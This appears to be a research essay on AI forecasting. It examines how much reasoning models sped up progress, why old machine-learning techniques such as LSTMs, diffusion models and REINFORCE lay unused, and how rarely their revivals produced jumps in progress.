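Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on the first three measures. If one of those is correct, progress sped up without a jump. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI also dated the acceleration on its index to April 2024, five months before o1 came out. A method that allows for a bend but not a sudden step could have placed the bend too early, or something else may already have begun to speed up progress. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months, so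 its data cannot separate the effects of the two.

The table uses index scores published by Epoch AI to estimate roughly how large the jump was in years of progress. It takes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.0 in June 2024, as the last point before reasoning models. It assumes progress would have continued at the old rate of 6 points a year and subtracts the elapsed time, as AI Impacts does.

| Leading model | Release | Index | Years ahead of the old trend |
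|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 0.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 3.4 |

The first step was small, and it could have been from 3 to 13 months given the uncertainty in o1-mini's score alone. As with AlexNet, the lead grew mainly because later progress was faster. Not all of the later lead came from reasoning training, since developers also kept improving data, chips and pretraining.

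### How much comes from longer thinking?

A reasoning model usually writes far more text before it answers, so the user pays for more computation each time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that this extra computation explains most of the improvement. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a trend line through them. The gap between the older model's score and the line at the same number of tokens shows how much training added without longer answers. The rest of the gain comes from writing more tokens.

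| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ho and Berg divided the gain about equally between training and longer thinking. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode off to measure the effect of training alone, but even in that mode it wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor. Ord is right to correct this. But the analysis covers only one pair of models and assumes that the older model was the base for the newer one.

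Such a split can also mislead, because the two parts depend on each other. Reinforcement learning made the long answers useful, as Ord acknowledges, so users could not have gotten the same benefit by telling the older model to write 30 times as much. The analysis does show that the jump was much smaller at a fixed cost per question. A tenfold compute-equivalent gain does not reflect this because it counts only training compute.

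A second paper by Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), considers further progress. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that 100 times as much computation per answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Early gains were cheap because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's cost about $1 million, or some 20% of the cost of pretraining. Once the two costs are equal, ten times as much reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord therefore expected only another improvement or two before cheap scaling ended.

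Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that most gains come with longer answers, but disputes how long the added cost will last. It estimates that the price of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. To score about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure weak, since it comes from a few points on one company's charts, and better algorithms can make the slope steeper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the price of a fixed score fell rapidly, but concluded that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models.

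Ord has also suggested that the cost of the best results may be growing faster than the length of the tasks models can complete. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that we should expect a job that takes a person ten times as long to use more computation. On this view, AI becomes less competitive only if its cost rises relative to what a person would charge. The distinction is useful, but the article illustrates it with invented data, so it doesn't show how much recent progress is of each type.

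Growth in the leading score on Epoch AI's index has not slowed since Ord's second paper. The score rose by 9.4 points between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 17 points a year. This is evidence against an early end to the faster trend. But the index does not hold the cost per answer fixed, so it cannot refute Ord's claim about where the gains come from.

### What was revived?

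Policy gradient methods stayed in use, whereas temporal-difference learning was largely dormant between Samuel and Sutton. AlphaGo used REINFORCE, and OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT on human feedback in 2022. Researchers had also tried REINFORCE on translation and other language tasks, with poor results. The closest thing to a revival was the return to simpler versions of the algorithm. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues went back to REINFORCE, Williams's method, for training on human preferences. It beat PPO in every combination of dataset and model they tried.

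They attribute the earlier failures to starting with random or weakly trained networks. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible next words, so the updates are much less noisy. They found that PPO's clip took effect less than 5% of the time, and that removing it made no real difference. But Xiong and colleagues, working on mathematics, found that a clip helped in one of their methods, so whether clipping matters may depend on the task.

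Pretraining also makes it possible for a model to earn rewards. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times, as in DeepSeek's training. If it succeeds 15.6% of the time, which was the DeepSeek model's average on AIME before reinforcement learning, there is a 93% chance of at least one right answer to learn from. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%, and it learns nothing from nearly every group of answers. DeepSeek similarly concludes that its pretrained model already had much of the potential and needed hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation. The pretraining data contained a good deal of worked reasoning, including some answers written by OpenAI's models.

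An observer in 2022 would have learned more by giving language models many attempts at hard, checkable problems and tracking how often at least one attempt succeeded than by rereading Williams's paper. The field already knew most of what was in the paper.

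## Why do techniques lie unused, and what brings them back?

A technique may lie unused because researchers lack the data or compute it needs, the available chips run it badly, it depends on another method nobody has found, or people have forgotten it or moved on to something more fashionable. There is some evidence for each explanation, and most revivals needed several changes at once. The most informative experiments, which concern compute, suggest that some methods have little advantage in small tests but a large one in big training runs, so researchers could have tested them fairly and still rejected them. Reading the old paper would not have revealed what such a method could later do.

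### Missing data

In the short Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross compares the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset in six well-known AI successes.

| Success | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | hidden Markov model, 10 years | spoken newspaper articles, 3 years |
| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
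| Google translation, 2005 | statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, same year |
| Watson at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet on photographs, 2014 | convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| DeepMind on Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 years |

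Wissner-Gross suggests that important published algorithms often go unused until someone assembles the right data. In the AI advances he reviewed, the algorithm was on average about 18 years old and the dataset less than 3.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. All six cases are successes, so we do not know how many large datasets appeared without reviving anything, or how many old algorithms stayed useless after the data arrived. The dating is also inconsistent. Wissner-Gross dates each algorithm from its first publication but Watson's documents from their latest update, although Wikipedia, one of Watson's main sources, was already ten years old. Some of the short lags were almost guaranteed, because nobody could reach near-human accuracy on ImageNet before ImageNet existed, and researchers tend to compete hardest on new benchmarks.

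A long lag does not mean a technique lay unused either. Speech researchers used hidden Markov models throughout the ten years before 1994, and banks were reading cheques with convolutional networks in the 1990s. These algorithms were in steady use and improving, so their age is a poor measure of neglect.

A better test keeps the data fixed and changes the method. Mihai reports one from the computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros in *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*. Efros had guessed where photographs were taken by finding the most similar pictures in a large collection. Google researchers later got better results with a neural network, but they also had more data. When Efros reviewed their paper, he asked them to run the simple method on the same data, and it did about as well. This supports the view that data was the constraint. But if almost any method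 works once the data exists, the data does not explain why a particular old algorithm returns.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a larger comparison. They took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small language models on the combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer designs a gain of 3.7, measured on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Separate fixed effects for design and data, added together, explained 88% of the variation in scores. So the benefit of the newer designs did not seem to depend on a particular dataset, at least among transformers of this size. Patel and Han also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text.

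### How much did better methods save?

If methods often lay unused for lack of compute, their benefit should depend on how much compute their users have. Most estimates of progress have assumed that it doesn't. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 for *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They fitted a scaling law in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, by an amount that grows exponentially with the calendar year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain in efficiency at about 22,000-fold.

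Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If laboratories with better methods need less data, statistical estimates will understate the value of data and overstate progress over time. Controlled experiments find that the exponent on data is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. As a first pass, this suggests that their estimated growth rate is nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would reduce it from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

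The bias could also be in the other direction, since the laboratories with the best methods may have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation between methods and data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts that this could be a devastating criticism of the earlier estimate.

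Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The complete modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Even with outside estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenization, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

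They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9 to 29 within the experiments. Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of a factor of 3,360 at 2023 levels. Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. Moving from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else they included contributed a factor of only 2.6.

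This would explain why older estimates found such fast progress. Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that if everyone switches to transformers and then only makes them bigger, a method like Ho's will keep showing algorithmic progress, because the transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with scale.

### How far can small experiments be trusted?

The total of 3,360 is sensitive to the two exponents. If the difference between them were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML gave 6,930. Their finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain was more robust when they varied the exponents, but it covers only the changes they included.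 They ran no experiments on data, which was the larger source of progress in Patel and Han's study.

Ho largely accepts that some gains depend on scale, but points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the projections extend to 10^23. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual assumption of a constant multiplier as "conclusively" refuted. That seems too strong for experiments this small. Gundlach and colleagues themselves say that more thorough tuning at every size might have improved the LSTM's curve.

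Later work also shows that the growing gap is specific to the older LSTM design and not shared by all recurrent networks. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared xLSTM, a redesigned descendant of the LSTM, with ordinary dense transformers in 672 training runs, from about 3 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. xLSTM had a lower loss at equal compute over the whole range. Several of the researchers, including the LSTM's co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, work at a company that develops xLSTM, but their runs were far larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues.

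This shows that a method's advantage can depend on when people test it, but it doesn't measure a revival directly, because the transformer was not a revived technique.

### A gain that starts at nothing

Suppose an invented method has a compute-equivalent gain of

gain = (C / 10^14)^0.2

where C is the compute the old method uses, in FLOP. The exponent is realistic. The curves for LSTMs and transformers imply one of about 0.28.

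| Compute for the old method | Gain | Compute for the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.63 | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| 10^14 | 1 | 10^14 |
| 10^15 | 1.6 | 6.3 × 10^14 |
| 10^19 | 10 | 10^18 |
| 10^24 | 100 | 10^22 |

A researcher who tests the method at 10^14 FLOP finds no benefit. The result would probably look even worse in practice, because people rarely tune an unfamiliar method well at first. If poor settings waste half the compute, the apparent gain is 0.5 at 10^14 and 0.8 at 10^15. A rival method with a constant gain of 2 would do better in both tests, although the new method, properly tuned, would overtake it at about 3 × 10^15. The researcher would be right to choose the rival for the work at hand, but it would be a mistake to assume that the result still holds ten years later.

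Testing at two sizes would give more information. Between 10^14 and 10^16 FLOP, the true gain rises from 1 to 2.5. With half the compute wasted, it rises from 0.5 to 1.3, which is the same proportional increase. So even a clumsy test would show the trend, if it wasted the same share of compute at both sizes and the measurements were precise enough. Extrapolating the trend to 10^24 FLOP would still be unreliable.

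Neglect can also turn a gradual gain into a sudden one. If developers adopt the method at 10^14 and increase their compute 4.1-fold a year, its advantage grows by about 33% a year and becomes part of the trend. The whole factor of 100 is available at once if they ignore the method until they reach 10^24, which is equal to a little over three years of compute growth. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes this point about future discoveries, saying that a method worth a factor of 3 today might be worth 100 if someone finds it later.

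Something similar happened with the balance between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others found that developers should increase model size and data in about equal proportion, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that puts the gain from this change at a factor of about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.2 at 10^20 and 3.4 at 10^22. Byrnes suggests that the correction took two years partly because it hardly mattered until training runs became very large, and partly because finding the error required many expensive runs.

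It is unclear how common such methods are. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that the most effective advances they studied tended to depend on compute, and all of these directly affected attention. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixtures of experts also grows with scale, reaching a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20 at 10^20 FLOP in the other. These results differ widely, but both suggest that the factor of 2 used by Gundlach and colleagues is too low for large models. Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought describes research in which filtering the training data helped small models, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

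### Unsuitable chips

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. An ordinary processor handles instructions largely one after another and fetches data through a narrow channel. Training a neural network mostly involves multiplying large matrices, so such a processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Graphics chips, developed for games and film, carry out many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with four graphics chips and two ordinary cores.

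That comparison shows how much cheaper the right chip can be. Google still managed the work on ordinary processors by paying for enough of them, so unsuitable chips did not make it impossible. Most researchers could not afford that many processors, so for them unsuitable chips meant too little compute.

A lack of suitable software can also leave a technique unused. For decades AI students learned LISP and Prolog, languages suited to logical rules. Hooker writes that researchers had no convenient language for building neural networks until Matlab added tools for them in 1992. Hardware may still be holding some ideas back. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising objects from different angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that now dominate AI.

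Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. A partial test comes from Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*. In a classic recurrent network such as the LSTM, the state after each word depends on the state before it:

h_l = f(h_(l−1), x_l)

Danieli and colleagues found a way to calculate all the states together, which suits graphics chips much better than going word by word:

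1. Guess the state at every position in the text.
2. Measure how far each guess departs from the rule above.
3. Approximate the rule by a linear one near the current guesses, and use it to correct all the positions at once. A method from the 1980s does this in about log₂ L rounds for a text of L words, so 1,024 words take about 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps.
4. Repeat the correction. Three times was enough for the networks they tested.

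Training ran up to 665 times faster than with a simple word-by-word program. At 7 billion parameters, the adapted LSTM had a perplexity of 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2 (lower is better). Training a model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule, takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The curves from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, at that scale, the old LSTM would need hundreds of times more compute than a transformer to perform as well.

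This is good evidence that slow training on modern chips helped to sideline recurrent networks, but it does not show that the LSTM of 1997 would have kept up. Danieli and colleagues simplified its internal connections and added convolution and gating layers that the transformer lacked, taken from a newer design called Mamba. These changes could account for much of the improvement. The remedy for slow training was a new calculation rather than a new chip, so a mismatch between a method and its hardware can be fixed by changing either one. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) similarly urges researchers to prepare algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available.

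### A missing partner method

A technique may have enough data and suitable chips but still fail because one other part of the system is wrong. Backpropagation needed smooth units, and REINFORCE worked poorly on language until researchers could start from a pretrained model. Hooker compares such failures to the opening of *Anna Karenina*, in which a single fault is enough to make a family unhappy even if everything else goes right.

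Ho and colleagues describe a direct test from 2022, when Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network that LeCun's team had used in 1989 to read handwritten digits. He kept its original size but changed the loss function, the way it updated its weights and the methods that discouraged memorising. Errors fell by 60%, which suggests that the 1989 network was limited partly by its training methods rather than its size.

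Partner methods also make it hard to test old components fairly. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gains from four changes made to the transformer since 2017 by reversing one at a time. The estimates multiply to a 3.55-fold gain, but reversing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33-fold. Similarly, in Patel and Han's figures, the separate gains from data and model design multiply to about 44-fold, but the combined gain was about 15-fold.

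Gundlach and colleagues draw an analogy to the Model T, Ford's early mass-market car. Its engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts no longer fit it. Similarly, an old technique that fails in a modern transformer may fail because everything around it was chosen to suit its rival.

### Fashion and lost knowledge

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic systems, which reason with explicit rules. Hooker argues that this fashion is hard to separate from the tools, since LISP and Prolog made symbolic work easier. The effect of fashion is easier to judge from researchers who ignored it. Small groups kept working on convolutional networks but did not succeed with realistic photographs until around 2012, which suggests that lack of interest was not the only obstacle.

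Fashion may have done more harm indirectly, by discouraging people from collecting the data the technique needed. Efros recalls that "data didn't really get much respect" because researchers needed new algorithms to publish papers. A larger and more interested community might have built a dataset like ImageNet sooner.

Backpropagation is a stronger case of lost knowledge. Werbos had already applied it in his 1974 thesis with the computers of the time, so neglect could have delayed small applications by up to 12 years, until the 1986 paper. But the repeated rediscoveries suggest that forgetting the method would not have delayed the field forever.

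### Where the warning signs were

Each explanation implies a different place to look for warning.

| What was missing | Example | Where the sign was |
|---|---|---|
| Data | convolutional networks before AlexNet | the release of a much larger labelled dataset |
| Compute | the Chinchilla recipe | a gain that grew from one model size to the next |
| Suitable chips | deep networks in the 2000s | early reports of training on graphics chips |
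| A partner method | REINFORCE for language | a known reason for failure, and a new method that removed it |
| Attention from researchers | backpropagation after 1974 | the old work itself |

A reader could have learned most of what mattered from the old work only in the last case. In the others, the paper supplied a candidate technique, and a change in the conditions around it showed that it was worth trying again. Some of these changes were public years before the revival. ImageNet was available two years before AlexNet, and Hooker cites work from as early as 2004 on running neural networks on graphics chips. New hardware can also be anticipated, since she estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop.

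A gain that grows with compute is harder to see early, because someone has to pay for tests at several sizes, but it becomes easier to find as budgets rise. Forethought observes that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a very poor version of it would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. Such a technique could stay unused for long only if almost nobody retried it with more compute.

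## How often have revivals produced surprising jumps?

Researchers have revived at least eight dormant AI techniques, and none clearly put the field ten years ahead of its earlier trend. Progress did speed up greatly after one of them, the convolutional network, returned to computer vision in 2012. Eight cases are compatible with a rate of jumps anywhere from zero to slightly more than one in three. The true rate is probably low, because researchers seldom publish failed revivals. The result that forecasters most underestimated came from reinforcement learning, which had never gone out of use.

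### Which cases count

A case enters the count if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone published the method at least five years before its return.
2. In between, few people in the field where it returned used or developed it.
3. The people who brought it back knew of the earlier work and published a test.

A revival does not have to succeed to be included, since a list of only successes would exaggerate how often revivals produce jumps. Evolution strategies and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks never reached wide use, so they are counted as attempted revivals. An advance counts as a jump only if it amounts to at least ten years' worth of progress. A change of slope means that later progress on the same measure was clearly faster.

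| Technique | Proposed | Returned | Dormant? | Link | Best measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1979 | 2012 | in mainstream vision | revival | 3–6 years ahead; yearly fall in error rose from 9% to about 40% | change of slope |
| Temporal-difference learning | 1950s | 1988 | yes | revival | near-expert backgammon, but no earlier trend | unproven |
| Hopfield networks | 1982 | 2016 | partly | revival | records on a few specialised tasks | little or unproven |
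| Fast-weight memory with the delta rule | 1991 | 2021 | largely | revival | compute-equivalent gain of about 1.16 | steady gain |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2013 | in mainstream speech and translation | revival | translation score of 34.8, against 33.3 for an older type of system | steady gain |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | briefly | revival | image score about level with the best rival | steady gain |
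| Evolution strategies | 1960s | 2017 | for training large networks | attempted revival | matched reinforcement learning on many games, with more data | little |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | 1957 (theorem) | 2024 | largely | attempted revival | worse than ordinary networks on most tasks | little |

The next table lists old methods that fail the rule, usually because people never stopped using them.

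| Technique | Proposed | Rose to prominence | Dormant? | Link | Best measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | yes | rediscovery | no earlier trend | unproven |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | no | continuous use | compute-equivalent gain of about 2 | steady gain |
| N-gram lookup | 1948 | 2026 | no | continuous use | compute-equivalent gain of about 1.09 | steady gain |
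| Q-learning on Atari games | 1989 | 2013 | no | continuous use | beat earlier methods on six of seven games; benchmark a year old | unproven |
| Policy gradients in AlphaGo | 1992 | 2016 | no | continuous use | about 2.5 years ahead | unproven |
| Policy gradients in reasoning models | 1992 | 2024 | no | continuous use | 0.9 years ahead; trend rose from 6 to 14 points a year | change of slope |
| xLSTM | 1997 (LSTM) | 2024 | no | continuous use | lower loss than dense transformers at equal compute | little or unproven |

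Attention appears in neither table, because its likeness to fast weights is only a retrospective equivalence.

The verdict on reasoning models describes the trend but does not establish its cause. In the scores that Epoch AI publishes, the best score among models without reasoning training rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 between March 2023 and February 2024, then reached 137.6 a year later. That 11-point gain is not far below the 14 points that reasoning models gained, although each score is uncertain by several points. Some of these later models may have learned from answers that reasoning models wrote. If they did not, something besides reasoning training was also speeding up progress. Epoch AI's estimate of the acceleration also depends on the measure, at 90% on its own index but only 40% on METR's time horizon.

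### LSTMs and diffusion models

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in 1997 for sequences in which an early item matters much later. It carries a memory cell from step to step, and learned gates control what is added to the cell and what is output. A forget gate, introduced later, made it possible to erase the cell's content. Because the cell mostly carries its content forward unchanged, the error signal can pass back through many steps without fading.

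Schmidhuber's group kept developing the LSTM while most speech researchers used other methods. In 2013 Alex Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Geoffrey Hinton used a deep LSTM to reach an error rate of 17.7% on TIMIT, a standard test of recognising speech sounds. In 2015 Google said an LSTM had cut errors in its voicemail transcripts by 49%.

Machine translation is an example of how a steady gain can look sudden from outside. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le combined five LSTMs and scored 34.8 BLEU on an English–French test. That beat the phrase-based system they used for comparison, which scored 33.3, but not the best system on that test, which scored 37.0. Two years later Google replaced its phrase-based translator with a deep LSTM that also used attention, and reported about 60% fewer errors in human comparisons. Users got the results of two years of research and far more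 computing power in a single update.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, a computer mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

The number a falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. At a = 0.25, for example, the mixture is 0.5 times the original signal plus 0.87 times the noise. A network learns to estimate ε from x_t. To generate a new image, the computer starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time.

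Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and others took the idea behind diffusion models from statistical physics in 2015, but few people pursued it for several years. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, who cited the 2015 paper, simplified the training and got much better pictures. Their model had an FID of 3.17 on a standard set of small images. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. An improved generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading type of image generator at the time, scored 3.26 the same month.

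So the revived method caught up with its rival before overtaking it. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol scored 4.59 on larger ImageNet pictures, compared with 6.95 for a strong GAN from 2018. The text-to-image systems of 2022 astonished many people, but also depended on huge collections of captioned pictures and better language models. Diffusion and its close relatives are still widely used for images and video. Of the eight techniques, diffusion probably changed its field most after AlexNet when it returned, yet the measured scores show no ten-year jump.

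### Returns with small or unproven effects

Evolution strategies train a network without calculating gradients through it. The computer makes n copies of the weights θ, adds random noise ε_i to each copy, and measures each copy's reward F_i. It then moves the weights towards the noise that did well:

θ ← θ + α/(nσ) × Σ F_i ε_i

where α is the step size and σ is the size of the noise. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed methods of this family in Berlin in the 1960s. In 2017 Tim Salimans and others at OpenAI applied one to Atari games and simulated robots. It spread easily over many processors, because they only had to exchange rewards and the seeds of their random numbers, and with 1,440 of them it taught a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes. But it needed 3 to 10 times as much data as a standard reinforcement-learning method to match it on most Atari games.

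The method returned again in 2025, when Xin Qiu and others used it to fine-tune language models with billions of weights and reported better results than PPO and GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle. That is promising, but a result on one puzzle is little evidence of how well the method would train reasoning models in general. DeepSeek trained R1, the best-documented reasoning model, with policy gradients.

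Kolmogorov–Arnold networks rest on a theorem from 1957. Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold showed that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built by adding up continuous functions of one variable:

f(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_(q,p)(x_p))

In 2024, Ziming Liu and others published a neural network based on the Kolmogorov–Arnold formula, which builds a function of several variables from functions of one variable. An ordinary network learns a number for each connection and applies a fixed function at each unit, while theirs learns a whole curve for each connection. It did well on small problems in mathematics and physics, but they warned that it usually trained about ten times more slowly than an ordinary network with as many parameters. Later that year, Runpeng Yu and others compared the two types at equal size or equal computation. Ordinary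 networks did better at vision, language and audio, and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks did better only at representing formulas.

The count of revivals excludes Hinton's 2022 forward-forward algorithm because it is a new method, although it borrows from his 1980s work on Boltzmann machines. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on false data, and each layer learns on its own to tell real data from false. On handwritten digits it reached an error of 1.36% after 60 passes through the data, while backpropagation needed about 20 passes for a similar result, so including it would only add another case without a jump.

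The evidence for the xLSTM is stronger. Beck and colleagues measured a lower loss in controlled training runs, but that doesn't show that a leading laboratory has adopted it. Kimi K3, for example, uses delta-rule layers for its recurrent memory.

### The share of jumps

None of the eight revivals produced a ten-year jump. If each had a probability p of producing one, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^8, which falls to 2.5% at p = 37%. The usual 95% range for p is therefore 0 to 37%. A common rule for small samples adds one imagined success and one imagined failure, which gives an estimate of (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%. Most of that 10% comes from the rule, because the data contain no jumps.

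The next table shows how the result changes with the rule. Under the strict rule, a method must have been dormant across all of AI for at least ten years, and only temporal-difference learning, fast-weight memory and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks qualify. The loose rule includes all fifteen methods in the two tables.

| Rule | Cases | Ten-year jumps | 95% range | Jumps or changes of slope | 95% range |
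|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 0 | 0–71% | 0 | 0–71% |
| Main | 8 | 0 | 0–37% | 1 (13%) | 0.3–53% |
| Loose | 15 | 0 | 0–22% | 2 (13%) | 2–40% |

The strict rule removes AlexNet, the most striking case, because a small group had kept working on convolutional networks. The loose rule adds reasoning models, whose basic algorithm was never dormant. So the two clearest breaks in trend involved old methods that people were still working on.

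These ranges don't include the uncertainty from poor records. AlexNet's lead might have exceeded ten years if the 2011 contest had gone slightly differently. Backgammon programs and the tasks on which Hopfield networks set records have no adequate earlier trend for comparison. If all three cases were jumps, the count would be three out of eight. That seems unlikely, but the surviving records don't rule out a jump in backgammon.

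### Failed revivals leave few traces

The eight cases are all revivals that people wrote about. A researcher who tries an old method for a week and sees no improvement usually publishes nothing. If there were ten such attempts for each published case, the count would be zero surprising jumps out of 88 attempts, and the top of the 95% range would drop from 37% to 4%. The number of unpublished attempts therefore matters more than any doubtful classification in the tables.

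The right reference group depends on what a forecaster wants to know. Someone who has just read that an old technique works well in a new model should compare it with other revivals that got that far, so the eight cases are a reasonable, if small, reference group. But someone who picks an old paper without such evidence needs to count the failures as well, which makes even 10% far too high an estimate.

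Counting jumps per year avoids the need to count failed revivals, because a break in a major trend is hard to miss. Between 1986 and 2026, one revival, AlexNet, preceded a clear change of slope, which gives a rate of 2.5% a year, with a 95% range of about 0.1% to 14%. Including reasoning models raises the rate to 5%. The early decades had fewer researchers and hardly any shared benchmarks, so a break in those years could have gone unrecorded.

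### Jumps in other technologies

Outside AI, large jumps are also rare among individual advances, though fairly common over the whole history of a technology. AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found that 32% had at least one jump that was both large (a century or more of progress) and robust. On average, only 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were such jumps. The two figures differ because many of the trends run for centuries, which gives them many chances for a jump. Both are best read as upper limits, because AI Impacts did not choose its trends at random.

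Lowering the threshold to ten years raises the number of robust jumps from 14 to 20, or roughly 2% of data points. If a revival were no more likely to produce a jump than any other new data point, eight revivals would produce none about 85% of the time. Even if each had a 10% chance, they would produce none 43% of the time. The absence of jumps in the AI count is therefore expected from ordinary progress, but it is also quite compatible with revivals being several times more likely to cause jumps.

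*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that account for all the large, robust jumps, including an Egyptian pyramid, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. None of the ten is clearly a revival of a dormant technique. The closest is the second transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1866. The first cable had worked for about a month in 1858, and most of the eight-year gap was due to a lack of support.

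Another of the ten suggests how dormancy could produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so years of steady improvement showed up in the record all at once. Convolutional networks similarly improved on digits and traffic signs before they had the data to compete on realistic photographs.

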